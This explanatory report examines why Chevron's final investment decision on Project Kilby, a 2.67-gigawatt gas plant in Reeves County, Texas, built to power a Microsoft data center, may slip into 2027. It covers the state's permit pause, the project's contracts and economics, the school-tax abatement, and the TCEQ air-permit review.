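# How Texas politics may delay Chevron's decision on a power plant for a Microsoft data center

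## The October 2026 report and the terms needed to follow it

Project Kilby is a gas-fired power plant that Chevron plans to build near Pecos in Reeves County, West Texas. It would have a capacity of about 2.67 gigawatts and supply only a Microsoft data center on the neighboring land. Chevron's partner is Joulent, a company that grew out of the investment firm Engine No. 1. When Chevron announced its contract with Microsoft in June 2026, it expected to make its final investment decision by the end of the year. With that decision, a company commits the full construction money to a project.

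On 1 October 2026 Tim McDonnell reported on the news site Semafor that Chevron's decision could slip into 2027 because of Texas politics. The Next Web, a technology news site, repeated the story the same day. Governor Greg Abbott had already halted two kinds of approval for data centers. In August he stopped new connections to the electricity grid. *Texas Gov. Abbott defends data center pause* (Jones, 2026) reports that he cited power and water supply in defending this policy after President Trump called it a mistake. On 21 September he also stopped environmental permits, including those for data centers with their own power plants, so the pause covered Kilby. The permit pause ended in November. That month Abbott lost his office and Democrats won most of the state's leadership posts (Walden, 2026, *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers*). The governor-elect has promised a new pause.

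### What the developers said and what others inferred

*Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision* (Stan, 2026) relays what an executive from each of the two developers told Semafor. Daniel Droog, Chevron's vice president for power solutions, said of AI projects across Texas that the "permitting and regulatory side has caused some slowdown or potential delay," but that Kilby was still on track to produce power by 2028. Early earthworks had begun, and the developers were finishing their construction contracts while they waited for permits. Michael Wortley, Joulent's new chief financial officer, said those contracts were days or a couple of weeks from being signed. He expected the project to get its permits.

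In Stan's account, neither man gave 2027 as the new date for the decision. Stan credits that date to Semafor's report, without naming a person as the source, and mentions no announcement by Chevron of a schedule change. The link between the permit pause and the delay is also an inference, though a sensible one. Chevron's *2026 2Q Earnings Conference Call Edited Transcript* (2026) records Jeff Gustavson, the company's president of New Energies, telling investors on 31 July that permitting and construction contracting were moving toward a decision "later this year." Chevron had therefore tied its decision to the permits about seven weeks before the governor stopped issuing them. Because the pause had no fixed end, a decision by December became hard to count on.

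These remarks don't support the stronger reading that Chevron had shelved the plant or begun to doubt it. The executives' optimism also warrants some caution, because Chevron wants to sell more plants of this kind and neither company gains by sounding worried about its largest one. Wortley's remark about the permits was a forecast of what a state agency would do. His remark about the contracts is more useful, because anyone could check it by the middle of October.

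The decision could move without changing the date for first power, partly because Chevron intends to build Kilby in phases, so "power by 2028" requires only the first turbines to run by then. Work done before the decision also saves time. But the slack cannot be large, and the developers had already used some of it. Bloomberg's *Chevron Picks Texas for First AI Data Center Power Project* (2025) gives early 2026 as the expected date of the decision and 2027 as the start of operation.

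### Chevron's plant and Microsoft's data center

The decision that may be delayed concerns only the power plant. The headline on Stan's article misleadingly calls it a "Chevron data centre decision," and her opening line, also misleading, describes Kilby as a gas-powered data center. Under the agreement that Chevron (2026) announced on 22 June, its wholly owned subsidiary Energy Forge One develops the power plant, and Microsoft operates the data center. Reuters' *Chevron signs power supply deal with Microsoft for Texas data centre* (2026) makes the same distinction.

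Microsoft announced its own project on the same day. The Substack writer lanin, in *What Microsoft and Chevron Left Out of the Pecos Headlines*, summarizes that announcement as a campus of roughly 2 gigawatts, which Microsoft would build over five to seven years. Microsoft decides how much to spend there and how fast, but the two projects depend on each other almost completely. All of Kilby's output would go to Microsoft, and the finished campus buildings would be of little use without electricity, so a delay to either project would soon delay the other.

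### What a final investment decision changes

A developer plans a large energy project for years before committing to build it. During that time it pays for engineering studies, land and permit applications, and often pays deposits on equipment with a long waiting list. This spending can reach many millions of dollars and still be a small fraction of the full cost. The final investment decision is when the company's directors approve the whole budget. Any bank loans usually close at about the same time, and the company tells the builder to proceed. Construction and testing follow, and then the plant starts producing power.

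Oil companies announce many projects that never reach this point. Some companies cancel a project even after that, but by then they have signed contracts that are expensive to leave. Investors therefore give the decision far more weight than earlier announcements.

Work on Kilby can progress before Chevron makes its decision, so earthworks at Pecos don't show that the company has decided. Construction had not started in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Chevron strikes agreement with Microsoft to power Texas data center* (2026). By October, earthworks had begun, but Chevron had still not made its decision. Developers often prepare a site early, at their own risk, to protect the schedule.

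### How much power 2.67 gigawatts is

A gigawatt is a billion watts. It is a unit of capacity, the rate at which a plant can deliver electricity. A large nuclear reactor has a capacity of a little over one gigawatt. If Kilby ran at full output all year, which no plant quite does, it would produce about 23 terawatt-hours (2.67 gigawatts × 8,760 hours).

Journalists usually convert such figures into homes. Fortune (2026) equated an earlier, 2.5-gigawatt version of the project with nearly 2 million homes, or about 1.25 kilowatts per home. *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil* (Blum, 2026) puts the present version at more than 2 million homes, in a county that has about 4,000 households. The conversion is only a rough guide because it uses average demand over a year, and a Texas house running air conditioning in August draws several times as much. The main Texas grid is a better comparison.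 Its demand has passed 85 gigawatts at summer peaks, and Kilby alone would equal about 3 percent of that.

Data centers used to need far less power than this. Fidelity's *Chevron advances plans to develop US data centers with power generation*, an article from March 2025, describes new sites 50 times the traditional size, each needing as much power around the clock as a mid-sized city. The article gives the traditional size as 20 gigawatts, but it must mean 20 megawatts, since 50 times that is one gigawatt, the size of site Chevron was then aiming for. Kilby is more than two and a half times that size.

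### Why the plant stands next to the data center

Most large customers buy electricity from the grid. *Chevron to build massive gas plant for Texas data centers* (Webb, 2025) describes Chevron's plan for gas plants that bypass the public grid and feed data centers directly. Electricity generated next to a data center and delivered this way is called on-site power. The industry also calls it "behind-the-meter" power because it never passes through a utility's meter.

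The main reason for a data center to bring its own power plant is speed. Gustavson told investors in July that the grid cannot keep up with demand from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, and that he expected the shortage to last for years. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the process of connecting to the grid supports his claim. A connection of one or two gigawatts can require long engineering studies and new high-voltage lines, and the customer waits in a queue behind others. A data center in West Texas can avoid the queue by using local gas. Pecos lies in the Permian Basin, the country's most productive oil field, where Chevron is a large producer. Bringing its own plant also helps a data center politically, because it can claim that it takes no electricity away from households.

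*Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas* (Lee, 2026) reports that Kilby would not initially have a grid connection, so the campus could not draw on the grid if a turbine failed. The plant therefore needs its own spare capacity, which is presumably one reason it is a third larger than the campus it would serve. On-site power also replaces the approval for a grid connection with an air permit for the plant. A data center that buys from the grid can leave that permit to someone else, but the whole Pecos project depends on it.

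Such a plant also needs an unusually firm power purchase agreement, which is a long-term contract to buy a plant's electricity on terms set in advance. Kilby's runs for 20 years and is "take-or-pay," which means that Microsoft pays for the capacity whether or not it uses the electricity. If Kilby lost Microsoft as a customer, it would have nobody else to sell to, at least at first, whereas a plant on the grid could sell to the market.

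### The three Texas bodies

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) is the state's environmental regulator. It issues air permits, which limit what a plant may emit, and stormwater permits, which govern runoff from construction sites. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and fine particles, so Energy Forge One had to apply to TCEQ for an air permit. The governor appoints TCEQ's three commissioners with the state senate's consent.

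The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) is a nonprofit company that runs the grid serving about 90 percent of the state's electricity demand. Its control room balances supply and demand from minute to minute, and its planners study whether the grid can take on large new customers and power plants. A project that starts without a grid connection needs little from ERCOT.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC) regulates the companies that own the power lines, writes the rules of the electricity market and oversees ERCOT. The governor appoints its members too. In the part of Texas where Kilby would be built, the PUC does not decide whether a private company may build a power plant. Its rules would matter to Kilby mostly if the plant later joined the grid.

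Normally, TCEQ is the only one of these bodies that could stop Kilby from starting up. Abbott's September order changed that by pausing permits. According to Stan, the pause was to last until the state's grid and water agencies had finished their audits of data centers. Kilby therefore had to wait for the grid review, even though its main selling point was that it didn't depend on the grid.

### The conditions for a decision

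Chevron's June announcement made the decision "subject to the completion of other necessary conditions," a phrase that Investing Daily's *Chevron's Power Play in Texas Isn't a Done Deal Yet* highlights. Chevron did not list the conditions, but they are fairly standard for a gas plant with one buyer. They come in roughly the following order, though developers work on several at once.

1. A customer. Without a contract for the output there is no revenue against which to judge the cost. Kilby has had one since June 2026.

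2. Equipment and fuel. Large gas turbines are scarce, and Joulent secured its supply years before it signed a customer, as its then finance chief, Brian Boland, told Argus. Most of the capacity would come from turbines made by GE Vernova and the rest from Solar Turbines, a subsidiary of Caterpillar. The fuel would be Permian gas.

3. Financing and tax terms. Chevron's chief financial officer, Eimear Bonner, said on the July call that the company's long-term spending range of $18 billion to $21 billion a year already allowed for Kilby. Developers of plants this size usually seek reductions in local property tax too, since the tax bill affects the return for decades.

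4. An air permit. Here the developers depend on TCEQ, and the governor's pause did its damage at this step.

5. Construction contracts. The usual form is a contract for engineering, procurement and construction, often shortened to EPC, under which one firm designs the plant, buys the parts and builds it. These are the contracts that Wortley described as nearly ready on 1 October.

6. Board approval. The directors look at the cost, the expected return and whatever risks remain, and then commit the money. They might do so with a contract still a few signatures short. They are much less likely to do so without the air permit, because Chevron would then owe its builders for a plant that it had no right to build.

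## The customer, equipment, money and schedule behind the project

By autumn 2026, Chevron had most of what it needed commercially to make a decision. Microsoft had signed, the turbines were in the manufacturers' order queues, and Chevron could supply the gas itself. The developers had not yet signed the main construction contracts, and it was unclear how they would divide the plant between them. They were also seeking a tax abatement that needs the governor's agreement.

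### Microsoft's commitment

The developers and Microsoft began by signing an exclusivity agreement in spring 2026, promising not to negotiate the same deal with anyone else for a limited time. Microsoft did not yet have to buy any power, and Chevron did not have to build anything. But Chevron could stop looking for other customers, and Microsoft knew that no competitor would take the turbines while the terms were being negotiated.

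The power purchase agreement of 22 June went much further, committing Energy Forge One to develop the plant and dedicate its electricity to the campus for 20 years, and Microsoft to the take-or-pay obligation. Both sides have confirmed the contract. Chevron's announcement quotes Noelle Walsh, Microsoft's president of cloud operations, and *Microsoft Expands Global Data Center Capacity with 2 GW Data Center* (2026), by Orrick, the law firm that advised Microsoft, describes the same deal. The contract looks like the most secure of the conditions for a decision.

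Neither announcement gives the price, the penalty for late power or the date after which a party could end the contract. Chevron signed in June but left its final investment decision for later, so the contract presumably lets it withdraw if it decides not to build. Contracts of this type often let either side withdraw if the developer has not met certain conditions by a fixed date. If Kilby's contract has such a date, it limits any delay by Chevron more strictly than a target in a press release does.

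The extent of Chevron's own liability is also unclear. Its subsidiary Energy Forge One signed the contract, and a parent company is not automatically responsible for a subsidiary's debts. A customer planning a 2-gigawatt campus would normally ask the parent for a guarantee, but neither announcement mentions one.

The contract also allows for later changes. Orrick describes a "path to future interconnection" with the public grid, and Gustavson told Blum that Kilby could join when the grid catches up, though he saw no urgency. Solar panels and batteries could be added too. Chevron doesn't need any of these additions to make its decision and is unlikely to wait for them.

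### Turbines and fuel

The plant would use at least seven large GE Vernova turbines and several smaller Titan 350 units from Solar Turbines, according to Blum. Gustavson told him in August 2026 that the developers had reserved equipment "a year and a half ago," or around the beginning of 2025.

To reserve a machine, a developer generally pays the manufacturer a deposit for a place in its production schedule. The developer later turns the reservation into a firm order and pays in installments as the factory builds the machine. A developer that gives up its place usually loses some or all of the deposit, although it may be able to sell the place to someone else.

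These places in the queue have become valuable because three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and they were slow to add factory space after orders slumped in the late 2010s. GE Vernova ended 2025 with more than 80 gigawatts of gas turbines on order or reserved. It was raising its output to about 20 gigawatts a year, so the queue was around four years long. A developer that joined in the middle of 2026 was unlikely to get a large turbine before 2030.

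Kilby's 2028 date therefore depends on turbine deposits that the developers paid before they had a customer. That gamble probably helped them win the contract, since Microsoft could have found land and gas from many other companies in West Texas. Reserving early probably also fixed a lower price than a new buyer would pay. But the developers can't leave the turbines at the factory indefinitely. The manufacturers build to a schedule, and the installments fall due whether or not the site has a permit.

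Chevron does not give delivery dates for the turbines or say whether every reservation has become a firm order. The total could also be higher than seven, since the stated figure is "at least seven."

Mixing turbine sizes makes sense for a plant without a grid connection. A Titan 350 produces about 38 megawatts, while a large GE Vernova turbine can produce several hundred. When a large turbine fails, the others have to make up the loss within seconds. The plant's spare capacity, about 0.67 gigawatts, equals roughly two of the large turbines, so it could cover the loss of one while another is under repair. The small units can follow changes in demand more closely and would probably be quicker to install for the first phase.

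The later phases would follow through 2031, according to Blum. This suits Microsoft, which is constructing its buildings over several years. It also means Chevron does not need all the turbines or all the money at the start.

Fuel is less of a worry, because at full output Kilby would burn about half a billion cubic feet of gas a day, around 2 percent of what the Permian Basin produces. Most of the basin's gas comes up with oil, so companies keep producing it even when the pipelines out of the region are full. At such times, producers have paid others to take their gas. This alone makes a large customer next to the wells useful to Chevron.

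Local gas may not stay so cheap over 20 years, because new pipelines will carry more of it to the coast. Chevron seems to have protected itself against higher gas prices. In its June announcement, the company promised cash flow "independent of oil and gas price cycles." If Energy Forge One sold electricity at a fixed price and bought gas at the market price, its profit would fall whenever gas prices rose. So Microsoft probably pays for the fuel, or pays an electricity price tied to fuel costs, though neither company has said so.

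Texas Pacific Land, a large landowner in the region, would supply some of the project's land and water. Chevron says the power plant would use brackish groundwater, which is too salty to drink. This matters because the governor cited water as a reason to halt data centers. However, Chevron's promise covers only the power plant, and the data center campus will also need water.

### What the plant would cost and earn

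Press reports put the cost of Kilby at about $7 billion. Chevron's June announcement gives no cost, and the company is not known to have confirmed the figure. It is plausible, since it works out to about $2,600 per kilowatt for a 2.67-gigawatt plant, and estimates for new American gas plants in 2025 and 2026 mostly ranged from $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt. If the figure dates from the earlier, 2.5-gigawatt version of the project, the current plant would presumably cost more.

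Chevron says it is "targeting mid-teen returns." The return here is the yearly rate that the project earns on the money put into it, over its whole life. A simplified calculation shows what the target requires. Suppose that Chevron spends $7 billion at once, pays no tax, and then receives the same amount every year for 20 years. To earn a rate *r* on a cost *C* over *n* years, it needs a yearly cash flow of

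*C* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*).

A 15 percent return would be about $1.12 billion a year after fuel and running costs. If the campus used 2 gigawatts around the clock, Microsoft would pay about $64 per megawatt-hour for the plant alone, before fuel. At 10 percent, which is closer to what regulated utilities earn on their shareholders' money, it would pay about $47. The real contract is surely more complicated, but the difference between the two prices gives some idea of how much extra Microsoft may be willing to pay to get power early.

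By the same calculation, Chevron's return would drop from 15 percent to about 12.7 percent if the plant cost $8 billion and Microsoft's payments stayed the same. That would be outside the range Chevron has given its investors. The contract with Microsoft fixes much of the income for 20 years, so Chevron has good reason to fix the construction cost before it commits.

Chevron's share of this cost depends on its partner, Joulent, which reportedly has the option, but no obligation, to take half of the project. Joulent is a young company and would need a great deal of outside money to pay its half of the $7 billion. The contract with Microsoft would help, since few companies are safer borrowers and banks will lend against 20 years of Microsoft's payments. But banks want to see the permits before they release a large construction loan, so a delay at TCEQ could hurt Joulent more than Chevron.

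Chevron could afford the plant without Joulent, so lack of money is a poor explanation for any delay at Kilby. Blum puts Chevron's market value at about $370 billion and notes that the company had just reported its most profitable quarter ever. The war with Iran had raised oil prices, and Chevron used most of the extra income to pay down debt.

### The school-tax abatement

Energy Forge One has applied for a reduction in school taxes worth about $227 million over ten years under the Texas Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation Act (JETI), which the legislature passed in 2023 to replace an older program. JETI lowers the property tax that a large new project pays toward the running costs of its school district. For ten years, the district taxes the project on half of its value, or on a quarter if the site is in a federal opportunity zone, an area designated for investment. Gas plants qualify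 because their operators can turn them on when needed, but wind and solar farms do not.

An application goes first to the state comptroller, who oversees the state's taxes and accounts. The comptroller must judge whether the project will eventually bring in enough tax to make up for the reduction. The comptroller must also find that the abatement is a compelling factor in the company's choice of site and that the company would not invest in Texas without it. If the comptroller recommends the application, the school district and the governor must both agree to it.

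The second finding is awkward for Chevron because Gustavson told Blum that West Texas was the place "we always thought" the company would want to do this first, citing its gas and the greater ease of getting things done there. Chevron could argue that it had a real alternative, since the Permian extends into New Mexico. But it is hard to believe that $227 million decided the matter, because in the simplified calculation above, losing the abatement would lower the return from 15 percent to about 14.7 percent.

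The application also allows a rough check on the cost of the plant. A saving of $227 million over ten years is $22.7 million a year. If this is half of the tax, the full amount would be $45.4 million a year. At a typical school operating rate of about 0.7 percent, that implies an average taxable value of about $6.5 billion, close to the $7 billion reported in the press. If the site were in an opportunity zone, the same saving would imply a value of only about $4.3 billion.

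Chevron said in June that Kilby would generate more than $10 billion in state and local tax revenue, but did not say over what period. A $7 billion plant that never lost value and paid 2 percent in property tax every year would pay $2.8 billion over 20 years. The $10 billion must therefore cover a much longer period or include other sources of tax, perhaps the data center, so it may not be directly comparable with the $227 million.

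It is unclear whether the state has approved the abatement. The comptroller publishes JETI applications and agreements, so a signed agreement should appear in those records. The timing now matters because any agreement Abbott does not sign before leaving office in January 2027 will need the signature of a governor who campaigned on restraining data centers. A refusal alone would be unlikely to stop the project, because the abatement adds so little to the return.

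### The construction contracts

The construction contracts were unsigned on 1 October, when Wortley expected to finish them within a couple of weeks at most. That period had long passed by early December, but neither of two press accounts of Chevron's 2027 budget, discussed below, mentions a signed construction contract. The developers may have signed without announcing it, since they have no general duty to do so. A listed builder would probably report an order of this size to its shareholders, but it might not report a contract signed in the last quarter of 2026 until February 2027.

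Chevron could sign a construction contract before deciding to build. A developer can at first give the builder only a limited notice to proceed, which lets it finish the design and order the parts with the longest waiting times, up to an agreed sum. The builder receives the full notice, and the right to spend the rest, after the final investment decision. This arrangement could let the developers fix the price while they wait for the air permit, but builders seldom hold a price open for long because their own suppliers do not.

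### The 2027 spending plan

On 2 December 2026 Chevron published its spending plan for 2027. *Chevron to Step Up Overseas Oil and Gas Spending in 2027* (2026), a Reuters report in Offshore Engineer, gives a total of up to $19.5 billion, $500 million more than in 2026. *"شيفرون" ترفع إنفاقها الرأسمالي إلى 19 مليار دولار في 2027* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, gives about $19 billion. The figures are consistent if $19.5 billion is the top of a range and $19 billion is its middle.

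Only the Bloomberg report mentions Kilby. It says Chevron's spending through affiliates, the companies it partly owns, will rise by 73 percent to about $2.6 billion. About 20 percent of that will go to Venezuela and 25 percent to chemicals. The rest will go to the Tengiz oil field in Kazakhstan and to Chevron's New Energies division, which includes Kilby. The report does not give Kilby's share.

The remaining 55 percent comes to about $1.4 billion. In Chevron's 2026 budget, the company running Tengiz accounted for about a quarter of a much smaller affiliate total, or around $400 million. If Tengiz needs a similar amount in 2027, about $1 billion is left for New Energies, the most Kilby could receive from this part of the budget. Kilby would get less than that, because the division has other projects, including hydrogen and lithium. Still, a sum of this size would fit a project that starts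 heavy construction during 2027, since half of $7 billion, spread over the years to 2031, is around $700 million a year.

Chevron also seems to have moved Kilby from its budget for American oil and gas production to its budget for affiliates. In the 2026 budget, it expected to record most of its power spending under American oil and gas production, "pending final commercial agreements." The 2027 budget for that category is about $7 billion, down $2 billion. Chevron is cutting its shale budget of nearly $6 billion by 15 percent, which explains only about $900 million of the drop. Part of the rest may be power spending that has moved to affiliates. A company normally uses the affiliate category for a business it owns with others and does not control alone, so the move would fit with Joulent taking its half. But Chevron has not explained the change, and the end of work on some offshore projects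 could also account for the rest of the drop.

The shale cut should not affect Kilby's fuel supply. A Chevron official told Reuters that the company would hold American production at 2 million barrels of oil equivalent a day, a measure that counts gas as well as oil.

Chevron has budgeted for the project but has not committed to it. The Bloomberg report lists the construction of a power project and data center in West Texas among the reasons for higher spending, but companies routinely budget for projects they have not approved. Chevron had also budgeted for this one a year earlier, six months before it had a contract with Microsoft, and had spent some money by then. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Chevron (2026) attributed part of that year's rise in spending to investments in power for data centers. If the decision slips far enough into 2027, the company can leave the money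 unspent or use it elsewhere.

### How the target dates moved

Chevron's expected dates have moved as follows.

| Date of statement | Final investment decision | First power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Early 2026 | 2027 | Bloomberg |
| June 2026 | By the end of 2026 | 2028 | Chevron |
| October 2026 | Possibly 2027 | By 2028 | Semafor for the decision, Droog for first power |
| December 2026 | No date given | 2028 | Al-Eqtisadiah |

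The first delay came before Abbott halted grid connections in August 2026. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the planned date for the decision slipped by most of a year and the date for first power by about a year. The most likely reason is that Chevron had no customer. In November 2025 it planned to decide within a few months, but nobody had agreed to buy the plant's output. The exclusivity agreement came in the spring and the final contract in June, too late for a decision in early 2026.

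Gustavson's account of the market supports this explanation. He told Blum that the large technology companies had talked about "renewable power only" until about two years earlier. Microsoft relaxed its climate goals to get power sooner, and a 20-year commitment to burn gas must have taken time to approve. A first contract of this kind between an oil company and a technology company was likely to run late.

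The state's permit pause is a good explanation for the second schedule change, but it may not be the only one. The developers also lacked construction contracts, and Kilby had already run late once for purely commercial reasons. So Chevron may not return to its original schedule when the pause ends in November.

The date for first power has moved only once, so the time between the decision and first power has shrunk. A decision in December 2026 would leave one to two years, depending on when in 2028 the plant has to start. If Chevron waited until June 2027, it would have six to eighteen months. Eighteen months might be enough for a first group of turbines on a site with finished earthworks, but six months almost certainly would not.

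Chevron had very probably not made a final investment decision by 2 December 2026, with about four weeks left to meet the target it set in June. Neither press account of its 2027 budget reports a decision, and both would likely have mentioned a commitment of several billion dollars to the company's first large power plant, even if Chevron had announced it earlier with its third-quarter results on 30 October.

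## How Texas decides on the plant's air permit

Chevron still had no air permit at the start of December 2026. TCEQ's three commissioners are due to consider the application on 16 December, according to Newsroom America's summary of the meeting agenda, *TCEQ to Weigh Guadalupe River Permit Settlement, New Power Plant* (2026). The application will be 14 months old by then. The governor's permit pause accounts for only about eight weeks of that, so Kilby's review would have been slow even without it.

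Energy Forge One asked for three permits in one application. Permit 181895 is the state air permit. The other two, PSDTX1684 for ordinary pollutants and GHGPSDTX260 for greenhouse gases, belong to a federal program called Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD), which TCEQ runs in Texas in place of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

### Which plants the federal rule covers

PSD applies to large new sources of pollution in areas where the air already meets national standards. Without it, companies could build until the air was as dirty as the standards allow. A new plant generally needs a PSD permit if it could emit 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant. For some industries, including large power plants that make steam, the threshold is 100 tons. Some developers keep emissions just below a threshold. SpaceX capped nitrogen oxides from a planned gas plant 1.14 tons below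 a federal threshold, according to The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026).

Kilby is far too big for that, and splitting it into smaller projects wouldn't have helped. TCEQ's *Executive Director's Response to Public Comment* for Fermi America's gas plant near Amarillo explains that a developer may use several permits but must count all of a project's sources together in the federal review.

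Once a plant crosses the threshold for one pollutant, the review also covers every other pollutant it would emit above a much lower "significant" rate. The table compares those rates with Kilby's proposed emissions, as listed in TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*. The figures are in short tons of 2,000 pounds.

| Pollutant | Kilby, tons a year | Federal "significant" rate |
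|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 886 | 40 |
| Carbon monoxide | 692 | 100 |
| Ammonia | 684 | none |
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | 605 | 10 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 269 | 40 |
| Sulfuric acid mist | 195 | 7 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 177 | 40 |
| Hazardous air pollutants | 139 | none |

Energy Forge One could revise these amounts during the review. They are also upper limits, since applicants normally calculate emissions for a plant running as much as its permit allows.

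### What the applicant has to prove

A PSD applicant has to show that it will use the "best available control technology" for each pollutant under review. This can be a device, a numerical limit, a design or a way of operating. TCEQ describes it as a method that is proven in operation, technically practical and "economically reasonable," so an applicant can reject a cleaner option that costs too much for the amount of pollution it removes.

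For nitrogen oxides, Energy Forge One proposed selective catalytic reduction. These gases form when the heat of the flame makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine. The operator sprays ammonia into the turbine's exhaust and passes the mixture over a catalyst, where the main reaction is

4 NO + 4 NH₃ + O₂ → 4 N₂ + 6 H₂O.

The products are ordinary nitrogen and water vapor. A good system removes about 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides, so without one Kilby might emit about 9,000 tons of them a year. Some of the ammonia passes through unreacted, which explains most of the 684 tons in the table. The operator can reduce this "ammonia slip" by spraying less, but then more nitrogen oxides escape. A separate catalyst would turn carbon monoxide and organic compounds into carbon dioxide and water.

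Kilby's proposed emissions give a rough measure of how strict these controls are. Based on its carbon dioxide figure, the plant would burn about 197 trillion British thermal units of gas a year. For that much fuel, 886 tons of nitrogen oxides works out to about 0.009 pounds per million British thermal units, or roughly 2.4 parts per million in the exhaust. American regulators have commonly required 2 to 2.5 parts per million from large new turbines with this equipment. Kilby's proposed rate is therefore ordinary for its type of plant, and TCEQ is unlikely to refuse the permit over it.

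The applicant must also use computer modeling to show that the air nearby will stay within federal limits. Fermi's modeling, for example, predicted a highest one-hour nitrogen dioxide level of 39 micrograms per cubic meter at ground level. TCEQ would have asked for nothing more if the result had been below 7.5. Because it was higher, Fermi had to add other pollution sources and the background level, which brought the total to 138 micrograms, below the national standard of 188.

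PSD also limits how much a new plant may worsen the air, even where the total stays under the standard. The allowed increase is called an increment. Fermi's plant would use 7.4 of the 9 micrograms allowed for fine particles over 24 hours, which leaves little for other plants built nearby. Pacifico Energy's GW Ranch, a very large planned project, is about 30 miles east of Kilby. TCEQ requires later applicants who need a full analysis to include the permitted emissions of earlier projects, so Kilby's modeling may have had to include GW Ranch.

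### Carbon dioxide and the comparison with Jamaica

Greenhouse gases have no national air quality standard or increment, but the applicant must still propose the best available control technology for them. For gas turbines, that has usually meant efficient equipment and good maintenance. TCEQ doesn't evaluate whether the plant's total greenhouse gas emissions are too high for the climate.

That total would be 11.56 million short tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, nearly all of it carbon dioxide. Grist's *Chevron Seeks $227M Tax Break in Texas* (2026) says this could exceed Jamaica's greenhouse gas emissions in 2024.

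The claim is fair as a statement about what the permit would allow. Kilby's limit converts to about 10.5 million metric tons, the usual unit for countries' emissions. Estimates of Jamaica's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels in recent years range from about 6 million to 8 million metric tons. Including other greenhouse gases raises the range to roughly 8 million to 10 million, depending on the method. Kilby's limit is higher on either measure.

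But this compares a plant's legal maximum with a country's actual emissions. If the campus used a steady 2 gigawatts, Kilby would run at about three quarters of its capacity and might emit around 8 million metric tons. That is about the same as Jamaica's emissions, and it's unclear which would be higher when all greenhouse gases are counted.

Later estimates for Kilby are higher. The Blaze cites a figure of more than 13.8 million tons a year from Oil & Gas Watch, a database run by the nonprofit Environmental Integrity Project. The plant's design had apparently grown. Global Energy Monitor's *Kilby power plant* lists 41 smaller units made by Solar Turbines and cites only the second public notice for their details. TCEQ requires that notice after drafting a permit. The same page lists three large gas turbines that run alone and two combined-cycle units, each with a gas turbine whose exhaust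 heat makes steam for a second turbine. That makes five large gas turbines. Press reports give seven or more GE Vernova machines, but they may have also counted the two steam turbines.

Fortune put the combined emissions of Kilby and GW Ranch at up to 45 million metric tons a year. GW Ranch's permit allows up to 33 million tons. If that figure is in short tons, as is normal in American permits, the two plants together total 40 million to 43 million metric tons, depending on which Kilby estimate is right. Fortune may have added short tons and labeled them metric.

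### The application's path through TCEQ

Energy Forge One filed its application on 17 October 2025, about four weeks before the press reported the plant's location. TCEQ's *Notice of Receipt of Application and Intent to Obtain Air Permit* followed on 24 October. By then the agency had found the application administratively complete, meaning it included all the required papers. The notice invited public comment, and people in Pecos could read the application at the county library.

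TCEQ was processing the application "in an expedited manner." For expedited processing, the applicant pays a surcharge, which the agency can spend on overtime or outside reviewers so that the application spends less time waiting for an engineer. This helps most in the technical review, when TCEQ's engineers check the proposed controls and the modeling. If they find mistakes, they send the applicant a letter with a deadline for correcting them. Expedited processing does not shorten the public's time to comment, relax the emission limits or remove anyone's right to ask for a hearing.

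After the technical review, the executive director, who runs the agency's staff, may prepare a draft permit and a preliminary decision. The applicant must then publish the second notice. Kilby had reached this point by early June 2026, when Ecoportal's *Texas avanza con los permisos para la nueva central eléctrica* (2026) reported that TCEQ had called a public meeting for the second stage of the review.

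TCEQ's calendar lists the public meeting for 7 p.m. on 10 June. The agency must hold such a meeting if a local legislator asks for one or if the executive director finds enough public interest. Residents can question the applicant and agency staff and put comments on the record, but nobody gives sworn evidence and no judge presides.

The staff must then answer the relevant comments in writing. TCEQ mails these answers with the executive director's decision, which is not yet a permit. For the Sandow Lakes gas plant in central Texas, TCEQ's *Decision of the Executive Director* (2025) said that the application met the requirements of the law, but that the decision "does not authorize construction or operation." Opponents have 30 days from the mailing to ask for a contested case hearing. If nobody does, the executive director can issue the permit without a vote. Otherwise, the request goes to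 the commissioners.

Kilby is on the commissioners' agenda, so somebody has almost certainly asked for a hearing or for the commissioners to reconsider the staff's decision, and the deadline for such requests has passed.

### How a contested case hearing works

A contested case hearing resembles a trial. An administrative law judge from a separate state office hears witnesses for the applicant and its opponents, then recommends whether TCEQ should grant the permit. TCEQ's commissioners don't have to follow the recommendation. Opponents usually need a lawyer and paid experts.

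Getting a hearing is difficult. The person asking must be an "affected person," someone the plant's emissions would harm in a way that the general public does not share. TCEQ asks how far the person's property is from the plant and how the person uses it. A group must name at least one member who would qualify alone. The hearing can cover only factual disputes about air quality that the person raised during the comment period.

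Kilby's location makes this harder for opponents. The site is about 26 miles by road from the highway junction at Pecos, according to the directions in the notice, and Fortune describes the area as scrubland dotted with oil derricks. Few people live near enough to claim a personal injury, though a rancher or farmer with adjoining land might qualify.

### The objections and the answers to them

The published criticism of Kilby is mostly about the climate. In a press statement, the environmental group Stand.earth estimated that three new gas projects, including Kilby, would raise the carbon footprint of Microsoft's data centers by 160 percent, to about 25 million metric tons a year by 2028. That objection would do little to stop the permit, because Texas does not allow a contested case hearing on the greenhouse gas part of the application.

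The review also excludes several common complaints about data centers. The notice for Kilby lists property values, noise, traffic safety and zoning as outside the review. *Find Track and Challenge TCEQ Permits for Data Centers* (Rose and Guerra, 2026), a guide for residents, adds light, flooding and whether the applicant has water.

Chevron has addressed some of these subjects anyway. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Chevron to build gas-fired West Texas power plant, supply Microsoft*, the company promised measures to reduce noise and light as well as the catalytic controls. TCEQ can hold the company to the emission controls because statements in a permit application become an enforceable part of the permit, while a promise about noise in a press release does not.

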